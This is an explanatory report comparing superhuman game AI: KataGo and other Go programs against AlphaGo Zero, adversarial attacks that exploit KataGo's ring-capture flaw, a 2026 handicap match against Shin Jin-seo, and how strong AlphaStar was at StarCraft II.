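Other developers rebuilt DeepMind's method within months. The best of their programs, KataGo, is now very probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero was, though nobody can confirm this with a match. Anyone can download KataGo, so people have tested it in ways they never could test AlphaGo Zero. Researchers trained a program that beats KataGo almost every time by exploiting a mistake that human amateurs avoid. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, given a two-stone head start, beat KataGo 2–1.

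### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Without DeepMind's networks, others had to repeat the training, and few had enough computers. Leela Zero relied on volunteers who donated time on their graphics processors (GPUs), as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes.

Facebook could do the same work in weeks. In May 2018, seven months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, Facebook (2018) released the program ELF OpenGo with its code and trained network. ELF had won 198 of 200 games against the strongest Leela Zero network at the time, and all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

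*ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gives the program's final record against those professionals as 20–0. The four players ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and each lost five games. The fifth-ranked player was Shin Jin-seo, who would play KataGo in 2026. ELF had 50 seconds per move on a single GPU and could not compute during its opponents' turns. The humans had no time limit and were offered extra money for winning.

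ELF won all twenty games against these four professionals, which puts the 95% lower bound on its chance of winning a game against them at 86%, equivalent to a lead of at least 317 Elo points. No comparable evidence exists for AlphaGo Zero. ELF's own estimate of its winning chances also dropped suddenly at several points, sometimes because it had misread a ladder, a long forced chase across the board that beginners learn to read. The professionals gained an advantage each time but could not hold it.

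The network that beat the professionals was a prototype. Tian and colleagues then trained a new one from scratch on 2,000 GPUs. It became superhuman after nine days and ended up about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. This run also gave further evidence of inflated self-play ratings. The ratings were higher for the same training when the versions of the network being compared were more closely spaced. They also kept rising during a stretch when comparing all the versions with one another showed the network getting worse.

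### How KataGo cut the cost of training

David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to learn the same way with far less computing power. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, described a 19-day run on at most 28 GPUs, which used about 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF, whose training had used about 74 GPU-years on the same type of chip, or roughly fifty times as much computing.

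To measure how much each change mattered, Wu trained a network without it for about two days and estimated how much longer that network needed to reach the same strength.

| Change in KataGo | Training time needed without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point, and the final score | 1.65 times as long |
| Global pooling | 1.60 times |
| Extra inputs and rules specific to Go | 1.55 times |
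| Mixing fast and slow searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves | 1.25 times |

Multiplied together, these factors come to about 9. Wu thought the true speed-up was larger because several of the changes helped more as training went on. He attributed some of the remaining difference to engineering.

KataGo's most useful change was to give the network more to learn from in each game. In AlphaGo Zero's training, a game of 200 moves or more produced a single result, a win or a loss, which didn't show which part of the board had decided it. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end and the margin of victory. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the error shows up in its predictions for that corner, so it needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

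KataGo mixed fast and slow searches to solve another problem. A network needs many finished games to learn who is winning, so each move should be quick, but it also needs deep searches, which take time, to learn which moves are good. KataGo searched deeply on a quarter of its turns, looking at 600 positions and later 1,000, and looked at only 100, later 200, on the rest. It trained only on the turns with deep searches, so it could produce many games quickly without filling the training data with moves from shallow searches.

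The search also had to try moves that the network considered unlikely, in case one of them was good. KataGo gave each such move a minimum number of tries, equal to the square root of 2 × P × N, where P is the probability the network assigned to the move and N is the number of tries so far across all moves. A move with a probability of 1% would get at least three tries out of 600. Most of these moves turned out to be bad, so KataGo subtracted the extra tries before training to keep the network from learning to favor them.

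All these programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer processes small patches of the board, so information about distant stones spreads slowly. Global pooling addresses this by calculating averages and maximums over the whole board and passing them to every point.

In three matches of 400 games each, KataGo beat ELF by the equivalent of 69, 81 and 96 Elo points. Wu also estimated that KataGo learned at least ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero. That comparison is rougher, because bugs slowed Leela Zero early on and it later used some training data from ELF.

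### The volunteer run since 2020

Wu's own training runs ended in June 2020. A public KataGo run began on 28 November that year, with volunteers generating training games on their own computers. By 8 July 2026, according to KataGo's training site, 1,413 people had contributed 95 million games, more than three times as many as AlphaGo Zero played in its 40-day run. Only 30 people contributed in the preceding week, but they added about 133,000 games.

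The networks have grown as well. Wu's original network had 20 blocks and 256 channels (the features each layer calculates for every point on the board). The strongest reliably rated network in July 2026 had 40 blocks and 768 channels. A contributor known as hzy and the company ZhiziGo trained it, and in April KataGo started using it to generate new games. The design of KataGo's blocks has also changed, so the number of blocks is only a rough guide to size.

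KataGo made a bigger change in the summer of 2026, when it released a network design based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. A transformer can directly combine information from any two points on the board. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reported significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. AI Sensei sells Go analysis that uses KataGo, so it has a reason to praise the new networks.

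KataGo rates its networks by playing them against one another, and they have played about two million games so far. It matches many different networks to reduce rock-paper-scissors effects, but according to its site, the ratings may still be slightly too high because only KataGo networks take part. Every network also gets the same number of positions to search, which favours large, slow networks.

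### Is KataGo stronger than AlphaGo Zero?

Without AlphaGo Zero's weights, nobody can play it against KataGo or compare their ratings, since no program has been rated on both scales. Even with the weights, the result of a match would depend on how much computing power each program could use for search.

The original version of Wu's KataGo can still be compared indirectly with the three-day AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that AlphaZero beat the three-day AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. Tian and colleagues called ELF "arguably comparable" to both DeepMind programs, and the original KataGo was somewhat stronger than ELF. This suggests that the original KataGo at least roughly matched the three-day AlphaGo Zero. The comparison between ELF and DeepMind's programs is the weak step,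 because ELF never played either of them.

The strength of the larger 40-day AlphaGo Zero is harder to compare because nobody outside DeepMind has rebuilt it exactly. But KataGo's public training run has lasted longer, with larger networks and a more efficient method. By 2022, according to Wang and colleagues, KataGo had used over 15,000 GPU-days of training, compared with 513 for the network that first beat ELF. KataGo is very probably stronger than the player DeepMind trained in 2017, though nobody knows by how much.

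### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

KataGo's strength in normal play did not protect it from an adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat it. Wang and colleagues could feed KataGo any position and see its output, but did not look at its weights. Their adversary started from random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, because the goal was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When choosing a move, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies.

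The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left stones scattered in KataGo's territory, and KataGo, which predicted that it would win, passed before capturing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, the territory containing those stones did not count for KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. Barring KataGo from passing early stopped the attack completely.

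Wang and colleagues added this ban and repeated the training. The new adversary found a much more serious flaw. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before, when it's too late to save the stones.

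More search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of what KataGo's training had used.

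Yet the adversary is a terrible Go player. Wang and colleagues put it on a public server for a month, and even novices beat it. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would place it over 600 points above KataGo, far above any professional. Its losses would place it below amateurs, so no single rating can predict both results. Wang and colleagues noted an earlier argument that strong Go players should rank fairly consistently, with little of the rock-paper-scissors pattern found among weaker ones, but their adversary is a clear exception.

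### Other programs and a human attacker

The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. Those rates are low, but surprisingly high for a program that loses to novices, especially since it still chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo.

A person could adapt the idea better than the program could. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to build the trap without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a professional beat anyone in normal play. Other people later used the trap against ELF, Leela Zero, SAI and FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent.

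Players had used KataGo as an opponent and teacher for about three years before this, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the flaw. Professionals tend to play good moves, and the trap requires a long series of moves that look pointless.

### Attempts to fix the flaw

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of training games from positions with a ring trap already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. The retrained adversary still used a ring, built slightly differently.

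In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each defence and measured how often the best adversary won when the defended program searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra training from hand-made ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
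| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A vision transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

The KataGo project had kept adding ring positions to its training as players discovered new ones. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network used a bigger, longer ring. Another adversary used no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for no gain, then used the ban on repeating an earlier board position to stop KataGo from taking a stone back. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

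In the alternating defence, an adversary looked for an attack, the defender trained against it, and the cycle repeated. Each new defender learned to beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new adversary could still beat it. One adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The defence was partly a success, because such an attack would have been much more effective against the undefended KataGo.

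Tseng and colleagues tested a vision transformer because convolutional networks were a plausible cause of the flaw. KataGo's developer had suggested that because these networks process the board patch by patch, they learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large rings. The transformer learned entirely from its own games and reached roughly top human level, winning two of three games against professionals. It had the same flaw, and at 512 positions per move it lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

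This makes self-play the main suspected cause, since copies of the same program may never set this trap for one another. But the transformer was smaller and weaker than the best KataGo networks, and Tseng and colleagues did not rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the flaw. Their result gives some reason to suspect that KataGo's 2026 transformers share the flaw, but they did not test those networks.

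Tseng and colleagues did find that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power. They suggested that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work, but finding new attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Another possibility is to train with a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar's League.

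### Would the same trick have worked on AlphaGo Zero?

The trap probably would have worked on AlphaGo Zero too, in some form. AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play with a convolutional network, as did Leela Zero, ELF and KataGo, and the trap worked on all three of those programs. The nearest thing to a test of AlphaGo Zero itself is an experiment, described by Wang and colleagues, in which Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy of AlphaZero with a similar method. They won 90% of games when it played without search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

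It is much less clear how often such an attack would have worked. Each program judges positions a little differently, so the KataGo adversary rarely beat ELF or Leela Zero without retraining. An attacker would have needed to train an adversary against AlphaGo Zero or play against it often enough to adapt the trap by hand.

The flaw limits what "superhuman" can mean for these programs. KataGo beats every professional who plays normal Go on equal terms, but it loses to a well-prepared expert who plays abnormally to exploit the flaw. This doesn't suggest that AlphaGo Zero was weaker than professionals in normal play. Lee Sedol and Ke Jie each played only a few games against its predecessors and didn't know that such a trap existed.

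Three years of public games against KataGo did not expose the ring flaw, but an automated search did. Critics say DeepMind should have let more people play AlphaGo, but public matches alone might not have exposed the flaw in AlphaGo Zero either. Giving researchers access to the network would have been far more useful, even if they could only submit positions and read the output.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

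DeepMind never published a handicap match between AlphaGo Zero and a professional, but KataGo has played one. In July 2026, at a tournament in Seoul marking ten years since AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, now the world number one, who started each game with two stones on the board. Shin won 2–1. *Humans strike back* (The Korea Times, 21 July 2026) called this the first official series win by a human over KataGo under these conditions.

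Two stones are worth roughly 18 points. According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Shin chose the two-stone handicap himself because he thought people cannot beat AI in an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage. He had five hours per game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

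KataGo's hardware is less certain. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* lists four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, but labels its text as machine-generated. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that KataGo could consider about 26,000 variations in its 20 seconds.

| Date | Result | Points KataGo made up from an 18.5-point deficit |
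|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Shin resigned, about 28.8 points behind | About 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move surprised Shin. He thought the move was a mistake worth about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. In the second game, he chose a well-known opening sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He also won a large fight in the centre. In the third, he concentrated on territory, and the broadcast's estimate of his winning chances never fell below 95%. These were ordinary Go strategies, with no sign of a ring trap.

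Three games are too few to measure KataGo's lead precisely. If Shin had the same chance of winning each game, the one-sided 95% bounds on that chance are 14% and 98%. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had also never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with two stones. This suggests that he may have been a little lucky, and that he might need slightly more than two stones for an even match.

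The match is strong evidence against some higher estimates. Before it, some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. If so, Shin should have had almost no chance with two. A player with a 1% chance of winning each game would win at least two of three about once in 3,400 series.

The conditions still favoured Shin in some ways. KataGo would play better with more time or faster hardware. Shin could also prepare against KataGo for months, which Lee Sedol could not do against AlphaGo. Shin noticed, too, that KataGo avoids desperate risks even when behind. A human giving two stones would set traps and complicate the game, hoping the weaker player makes a mistake. A program that did the same might be able to give larger handicaps.

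Human players have also improved. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought that even three stones would have been difficult without ten years of learning from programs. The 2017 programs may therefore have been further ahead of the players of their time than they would be of Shin now. Two stones can't be reliably converted into Elo points, so the match can't confirm or refute AlphaGo Zero's 1,400-point lead on paper over top professionals. But if KataGo is the stronger program, AlphaGo Zero probably couldn't have given the Shin of 2026 much more than two stones under similar conditions.

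A handicap measures the gap in strength between two players only for a particular style of play. KataGo played a close match against the world's best player while giving two stones, yet it lost to Pelrine even when it received nine.

### How far are the programs from perfect play?

Even the best Go programs are still some way from perfect play. A perfect player would gain nothing from more time to think, since it would already know the best move. But Tian and colleagues found that doubling ELF's search made its final network about 200 Elo points stronger, and the estimate on KataGo's site is that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 points. These gains may be inflated because they were measured mostly in games between similar programs, but they are too large for that to explain them entirely.

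Perfect play should be much easier to reach on a 9×9 Go board, which has 81 points, than on the full 19×19 board, which has 361. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a specialised network trained on extra 9×9 games, which three personal GPUs generated over several months. It became much stronger at 9×9 than the main KataGo networks. The main networks were therefore well short of perfect play even on the small board, and they were probably no closer to it on the full board.

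KataGo's developers then used the specialised network to create 9×9 opening books, according to the project's *New Training Data Gen, Metal Support, Many Bugfixes*. An opening book stores early-game positions with the best moves the program found for each. These books are probably the closest thing to perfect 9×9 play that people can consult, but they are not a mathematical solution, because they rely on a network's judgement wherever the search stops. If the network misjudges a type of position, the book may contain the same error. Such errors can occur even on small boards, as Tseng and colleagues' transformer misjudged ring positions at 11×11.

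Nobody knows how many Elo points or stones separate the best programs from perfect play on the full board, because there is no perfect player to compare them with. If KataGo has passed AlphaGo Zero and still gains this much from extra search, DeepMind stopped well below the highest level its method could reach.

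## Did AlphaStar become superhuman at StarCraft, and has any program since?

AlphaStar did not become superhuman at StarCraft II under limits close to a human player's. The version that beat two professionals in December 2018 could see and act in ways people can't. The more restricted version of 2019 reached a lower rating than one of those professionals. Several teams have built StarCraft II programs since. One team reported that its program beat top professionals, but in too few games to prove that the program was better.

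The two versions of AlphaStar differed so much that a result for one says little about the other.

| | December 2018 | Final version, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Every visible unit on the map at once | A camera it had to move |
| Speed limit | Looser | 22 actions in five seconds |
| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
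| Opponents | TLO and MaNa | Anonymous online players |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | 61 wins in 90 games |

### The matches of December 2018

TLO is a professional Zerg player, but he had to play Protoss because AlphaStar could only play Protoss against Protoss. DeepMind called him a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, but Synced (2019) quoted him as rating his Protoss "not pro level", though probably in the top one percent of players. He had practised for about a hundred games. His 5–0 defeat is therefore weak evidence about how AlphaStar compared with professionals. MaNa was a much better test, because he specialises in Protoss and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players.

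Neither man played the same opponent twice. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Rick Korzekwa (2019) of AI Impacts explained that DeepMind used a different agent from its League for each game and had trained the agents to favour different units. A weakness that a player spotted in one game might therefore not be there in the next. Lee Sedol, by contrast, played five games against one version of AlphaGo.

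DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it live in January 2019 by harassing it and exploiting its poor unit management. Korzekwa considered three explanations. The program may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or all the agents may have had obvious flaws that MaNa needed a few games to find. He favoured the first two. The camera version had trained for only seven days. The agents that beat TLO had trained for the same time, and they lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. But he found shared flaws hard to dismiss, because accounts that seemed to be AlphaStar later made similar mistakes online.

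The defeat also casts doubt on DeepMind's internal ratings. DeepMind estimated that after a week of training, its camera version exceeded 7,000 MMR, well above MaNa's rating. The final Protoss agent trained for 44 days but reached only 6,275 against people. The tighter speed limit may explain part of the difference. The rest may be the same inflation that affected Go ratings, since the 7,000 figure came from an internal leaderboard.

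### The dispute over speed

A StarCraft player with a smaller army can win a fight by controlling each unit better, for example by pulling back a damaged unit just before it dies. A program that does this faster and more accurately than any person may win without making better decisions. After the December matches, many players complained that AlphaStar had won this way.

DeepMind defended the result mainly by citing averages. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM) in these matches, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind concluded that the program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking or its view of the map. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure included rapid-fire hotkeys and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

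Average actions per minute (APM) can mislead, because a player's actions are not equally useful. Korzekwa found that in the second game against MaNa, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached 615 APM and AlphaStar's reached 495. MaNa hit his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar hit its peak in a battle, giving precise commands to individual units.

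For a fair comparison, Korzekwa measured how fast people play while fighting. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, found 51 tournament replays and analysed 15. For each player, he recorded the three highest five-second peaks in speed and two to four more five-second stretches of combat, then watched the replay to judge whether the player was mainly fighting. He also examined about ten peaks from each of the five games between AlphaStar and MaNa.

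| Measure (over five seconds) | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Lowest combat peak of a winning professional | 215 |
| Lowest combat peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 |

Some human peaks in combat were higher, but these tended to include repeated clicks or orders to produce units. Korzekwa could not confidently say that any human had exceeded 400–450 APM with fighting commands alone. AlphaStar averaged over 400 APM for five seconds in 14 cases, and in six it kept up more than 500 APM for longer than five seconds, with no wasted clicks.

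He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the match, and that AlphaStar probably won through speed. He was less sure of this than many of DeepMind's critics. He was not an expert player, he had sorted fighting from other play by eye, and his software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters when the periods are only five seconds long. His sample of fast players came from a small number of Reddit users.

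These errors would have to be large to close the gap between 200–350 and nearly 500. Korzekwa's data are good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than people do, and the averages DeepMind published don't contradict them. But the data don't prove that a slower AlphaStar would have lost. Proving that would have taken a rematch with only the speed limit lowered, but DeepMind also changed the view, the races, the maps and the training.

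### How the League looked for weaknesses

Ordinary self-play has trouble with StarCraft II because a strategy can beat most opponents but always lose to one. Suppose an agent trains against 100 earlier versions, chosen equally often, and always beats 99 of them but always loses to the other. It wins 99% of its games, so training does little to fix the weakness. A human opponent who finds the strategy that beats it can use that strategy every time.

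DeepMind's League addressed this by choosing hard opponents more often. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the rule. If the agent's chance of beating an opponent is x, the chance of picking that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates play on the hardest opponents. An opponent that the agent always beats has a weight of zero. In the example above, the agent would play every one of these games against the one version it can't beat.

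This rule only helps with weaknesses that some player in the League already exploits. To find new ones, DeepMind trained twelve agents of three kinds side by side:

- Three main agents, one per race, learned to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% under the rule above against all past players. The other 15% were against past exploiters and against old main agents that they had forgotten how to beat.
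- Three main exploiters attacked only the main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy as a permanent opponent. It then reset the exploiter to the network that imitated people, so that it would start a fresh search.
- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the League could beat. DeepMind reset them too, but only a quarter of the time.

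An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. It can rely on a surprise attack that any prepared opponent would stop, much as KataGo's adversary relied on a trap that amateurs avoid. In AlphaStar's training, though, the main agent keeps playing a saved copy of the exploiter until it learns a defence. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* describes a probable result that TLO showed a reporter. AlphaStar left a planned gap in a wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, credited this especially to the exploiters, which would have got through an imperfect wall.

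Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' contribution in a smaller experiment, with Protoss playing Protoss on one map. Main agents trained alone reached 1,540 points on an internal scale. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters to 1,824. By the end of the full training run, the League contained almost 900 saved players. Some of these formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player won at least 70% of its games against the next. About three million cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 involved main agents alone, so the main agents had become much more consistent, at least against one another.

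All these opponents started from the same imitation of human play, though. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained without any human data reached only 149 points, because random exploration almost never finds a sensible way to play a whole game. But DeepMind also penalised agents during training for straying from the human style, so they mostly explored strategies close to those people use and may have missed an attack as strange as the ring trap in Go.

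### The Grandmaster test

In July 2019, players on the European server could opt in to being matched against AlphaStar, and most did. They didn't know when they were playing it. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents and maps as it would for a human player, and AlphaStar wasn't given its opponents' identities.

DeepMind tested AlphaStar at three stages of training. The first version, trained only to imitate people, played 30 games with each race and averaged 3,699 MMR. A midpoint version, after 27 days in the League, reached the top 0.5% of players. Its test ended early because people had identified it. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* explains that people noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and that replays showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a person.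 DeepMind then spread the final version's games over more accounts.

The final version played 30 games with each race.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating (MMR) | Wins | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

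DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. Its ratings with all three races fell within Grandmaster, which is limited to the top 200 players in each region. Its level varied by race, and it played too few games in each match-up for those individual results to mean much.

AlphaStar played on only four maps. Blizzard had changed its pool of seven maps a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used the four that AlphaStar had trained on instead of retraining it. Human players may also exclude up to three maps, so this was a smaller advantage than it sounds.

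### How far was AlphaStar from the best players?

Because DeepMind used many accounts, it calculated the final ratings itself from the results and the opponents' ratings. It used Blizzard's model, in which a player with a lead of d points wins with a probability of about

Φ(d / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 400 points gives a 76% chance of winning, the same as a lead of 200 points on the Elo scale. An MMR gap is therefore worth about half as much as an equal Elo gap.

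DeepMind checked its calculation on TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334, almost the same as the 6,336 that Blizzard's server reported. His rating is a useful comparison because he was a professional but not one of the very best. The table applies the formula to him and to a hypothetical champion rated 7,000. It also converts AlphaStar's percentiles into the number of European players ranked above it.

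| AlphaStar's race | Ranked Europeans above it | Expected score against TLO | Expected score against a player rated 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | about 60 | 46% | 10% |
| Terran | about 130 | 31% | 5% |
| Zerg | about 220 | 19% | 2% |

The ratings are uncertain because each depends on only 30 games. If the opponents for each race were of similar strength, the 95% margin of error is about 300 points for Protoss and 260 for Terran and Zerg. AlphaStar's Protoss may have been somewhat better than TLO, but it would still have been an underdog against a champion. Its 83% win rate came mostly against weaker players, and by the same formula, its typical opponent was rated about 5,700.

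Scientific American reported very different reactions from two outside researchers. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University had not expected AI to be "essentially superhuman" at the game so soon. Dave Churchill of Memorial University in Newfoundland called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to world champion level. A superhuman program would have to beat the best player, and the ratings support Churchill, though they also show that AlphaStar was better than nearly all StarCraft II players.

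### "Without any game restrictions"

DeepMind used this phrase for both versions. It was true of the game's rules, since AlphaStar played the same game as everyone else, with no units removed. But the December 2018 match was a limited test because it used only one match-up and one map, and gave AlphaStar a whole-map view.

The 2019 version came much closer to human conditions. In an internal test against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, the imitation network won 96% of games without a camera and 87% with one, so the camera was a real handicap. Several differences remained:

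- AlphaStar received lists of numbers instead of a picture. Vinyals and colleagues note that these included facts that a person must remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until its next attack and units hidden behind others.
- It could select its own units anywhere on the map, which people can do less flexibly, and choose target locations outside the camera's view more accurately than people can. Inside the camera's view it was less accurate.
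- It did not use a mouse or keyboard, so it could not press the wrong key.

Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar couldn't act outside its camera view, but according to his paper, only some actions, such as placing buildings, required the target to be in view. It also reports that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit the abilities that human players lacked, because it had learned from human play.

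AlphaStar's speed limit was 22 actions in five seconds, or 264 actions per minute (APM). But one of its actions could combine selecting a unit, choosing an ability and picking a target, which the game may count as three. The limit could therefore allow almost 800 APM as the game counts it. However, camera movements, which the game doesn't count as actions, used up part of AlphaStar's allowance.

AlphaStar's actual speeds were more modest. Playing Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute (a measure the game reports alongside APM), compared with 165 for people. It exceeded 503 only 0.1% of the time, while people exceeded 739 that often. But human peaks can be misleading, as they were in the MaNa match. The human maximum for Zerg was 4,166, a speed nobody reaches by clicking. A player probably held down a key to repeat an order, which Korzekwa had found in another professional's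 replay.

These figures cover whole games, so they don't show whether AlphaStar still acted faster than people in combat. Korzekwa looked at replays from suspected AlphaStar accounts in the summer of 2019 and saw peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat. He analysed these replays less carefully than the December games and wasn't certain that all the accounts were AlphaStar's.

Another of DeepMind's experiments suggests that the final 2019 version of AlphaStar could have been a little slower and about as strong, though the experiment tested agents only against other programs. When Vinyals and colleagues halved the limit on how fast the agent could act during training, it lost only 4 of its 1,540 points. When they removed the limit, it lost 148. They suspected that a faster agent spent more of its training perfecting its control of units and less learning different strategies.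 TLO similarly told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits, AlphaStar often favoured a single unit and a perfectly executed attack.

### The BlizzCon games

AlphaStar played in public once more. *Take That, Humans!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that visitors queued to play it at BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, in November 2019. One of its opponents appears to have been Joona "Serral" Sotala of Finland, the 2018 world champion.

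The evidence about Serral's games against AlphaStar is poor. In a Team Liquid forum thread (franzji, 2019), one member linked to posts by TLO and wrote that AlphaStar had won 4–1, with both sides playing Zerg. Another wrote that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, and a third thought the game involved Protoss. DeepMind's paper had already come out, and there seems to be no official record of the conditions or results.

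If the score is right, it's surprising, because even AlphaStar's Protoss would win at least four of five games against a player rated 7,000 only about once in 2,000 tries. Either the unfamiliar equipment hurt Serral badly, or AlphaStar was stronger than its rating, perhaps in that match-up. The equipment could easily have made a large difference, since professionals rely on hotkeys to control an army and several bases at once. The games are a good reason to want a proper match, but even under fair conditions, a 4–1 score would only give the same 34% lower bound on AlphaStar's win rate as AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol gave for AlphaGo.

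### What the tests left open

DeepMind never held a formal match between the 2019 version of AlphaStar and a champion. Scientific American reported that the lab considered its benchmark met and the StarCraft II challenge complete, even though AlphaStar had not reached the point of beating the world's best player, as programs had done in chess and Go. David Silver, who co-led the project, indicated that the lab might rest at this point.

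DeepMind also did not test the final version against people who could study it. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that they chose anonymous play to estimate AlphaStar's strength under stable conditions, and that this did not directly measure how well opponents could exploit the program over repeated games. Such exploitation could matter a great deal in StarCraft II, because professionals prepare for particular opponents. MaNa needed only six games against various agents to find a tactic that worked.

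Reports of AlphaStar's mistakes suggest that preparation would have helped its opponents. Players who shared replays of suspected AlphaStar games said that it trapped itself behind its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with a failing plan. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that he had seen it blow up its own units. One forum member who had studied the official replays complained that it repeatedly walked into the same trap. Some of these mistakes may come from earlier versions, but a player who knew about them could have tried to provoke them.

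AlphaStar also never played from screen pixels, the condition set in a 2016 survey that asked AI experts about StarCraft. A program that has to recognise units in an image could miss one in a crowded battle, as people do. Korzekwa got the impression from talking to machine learning researchers that playing from pixels was within reach, but DeepMind did not publish a test of it.

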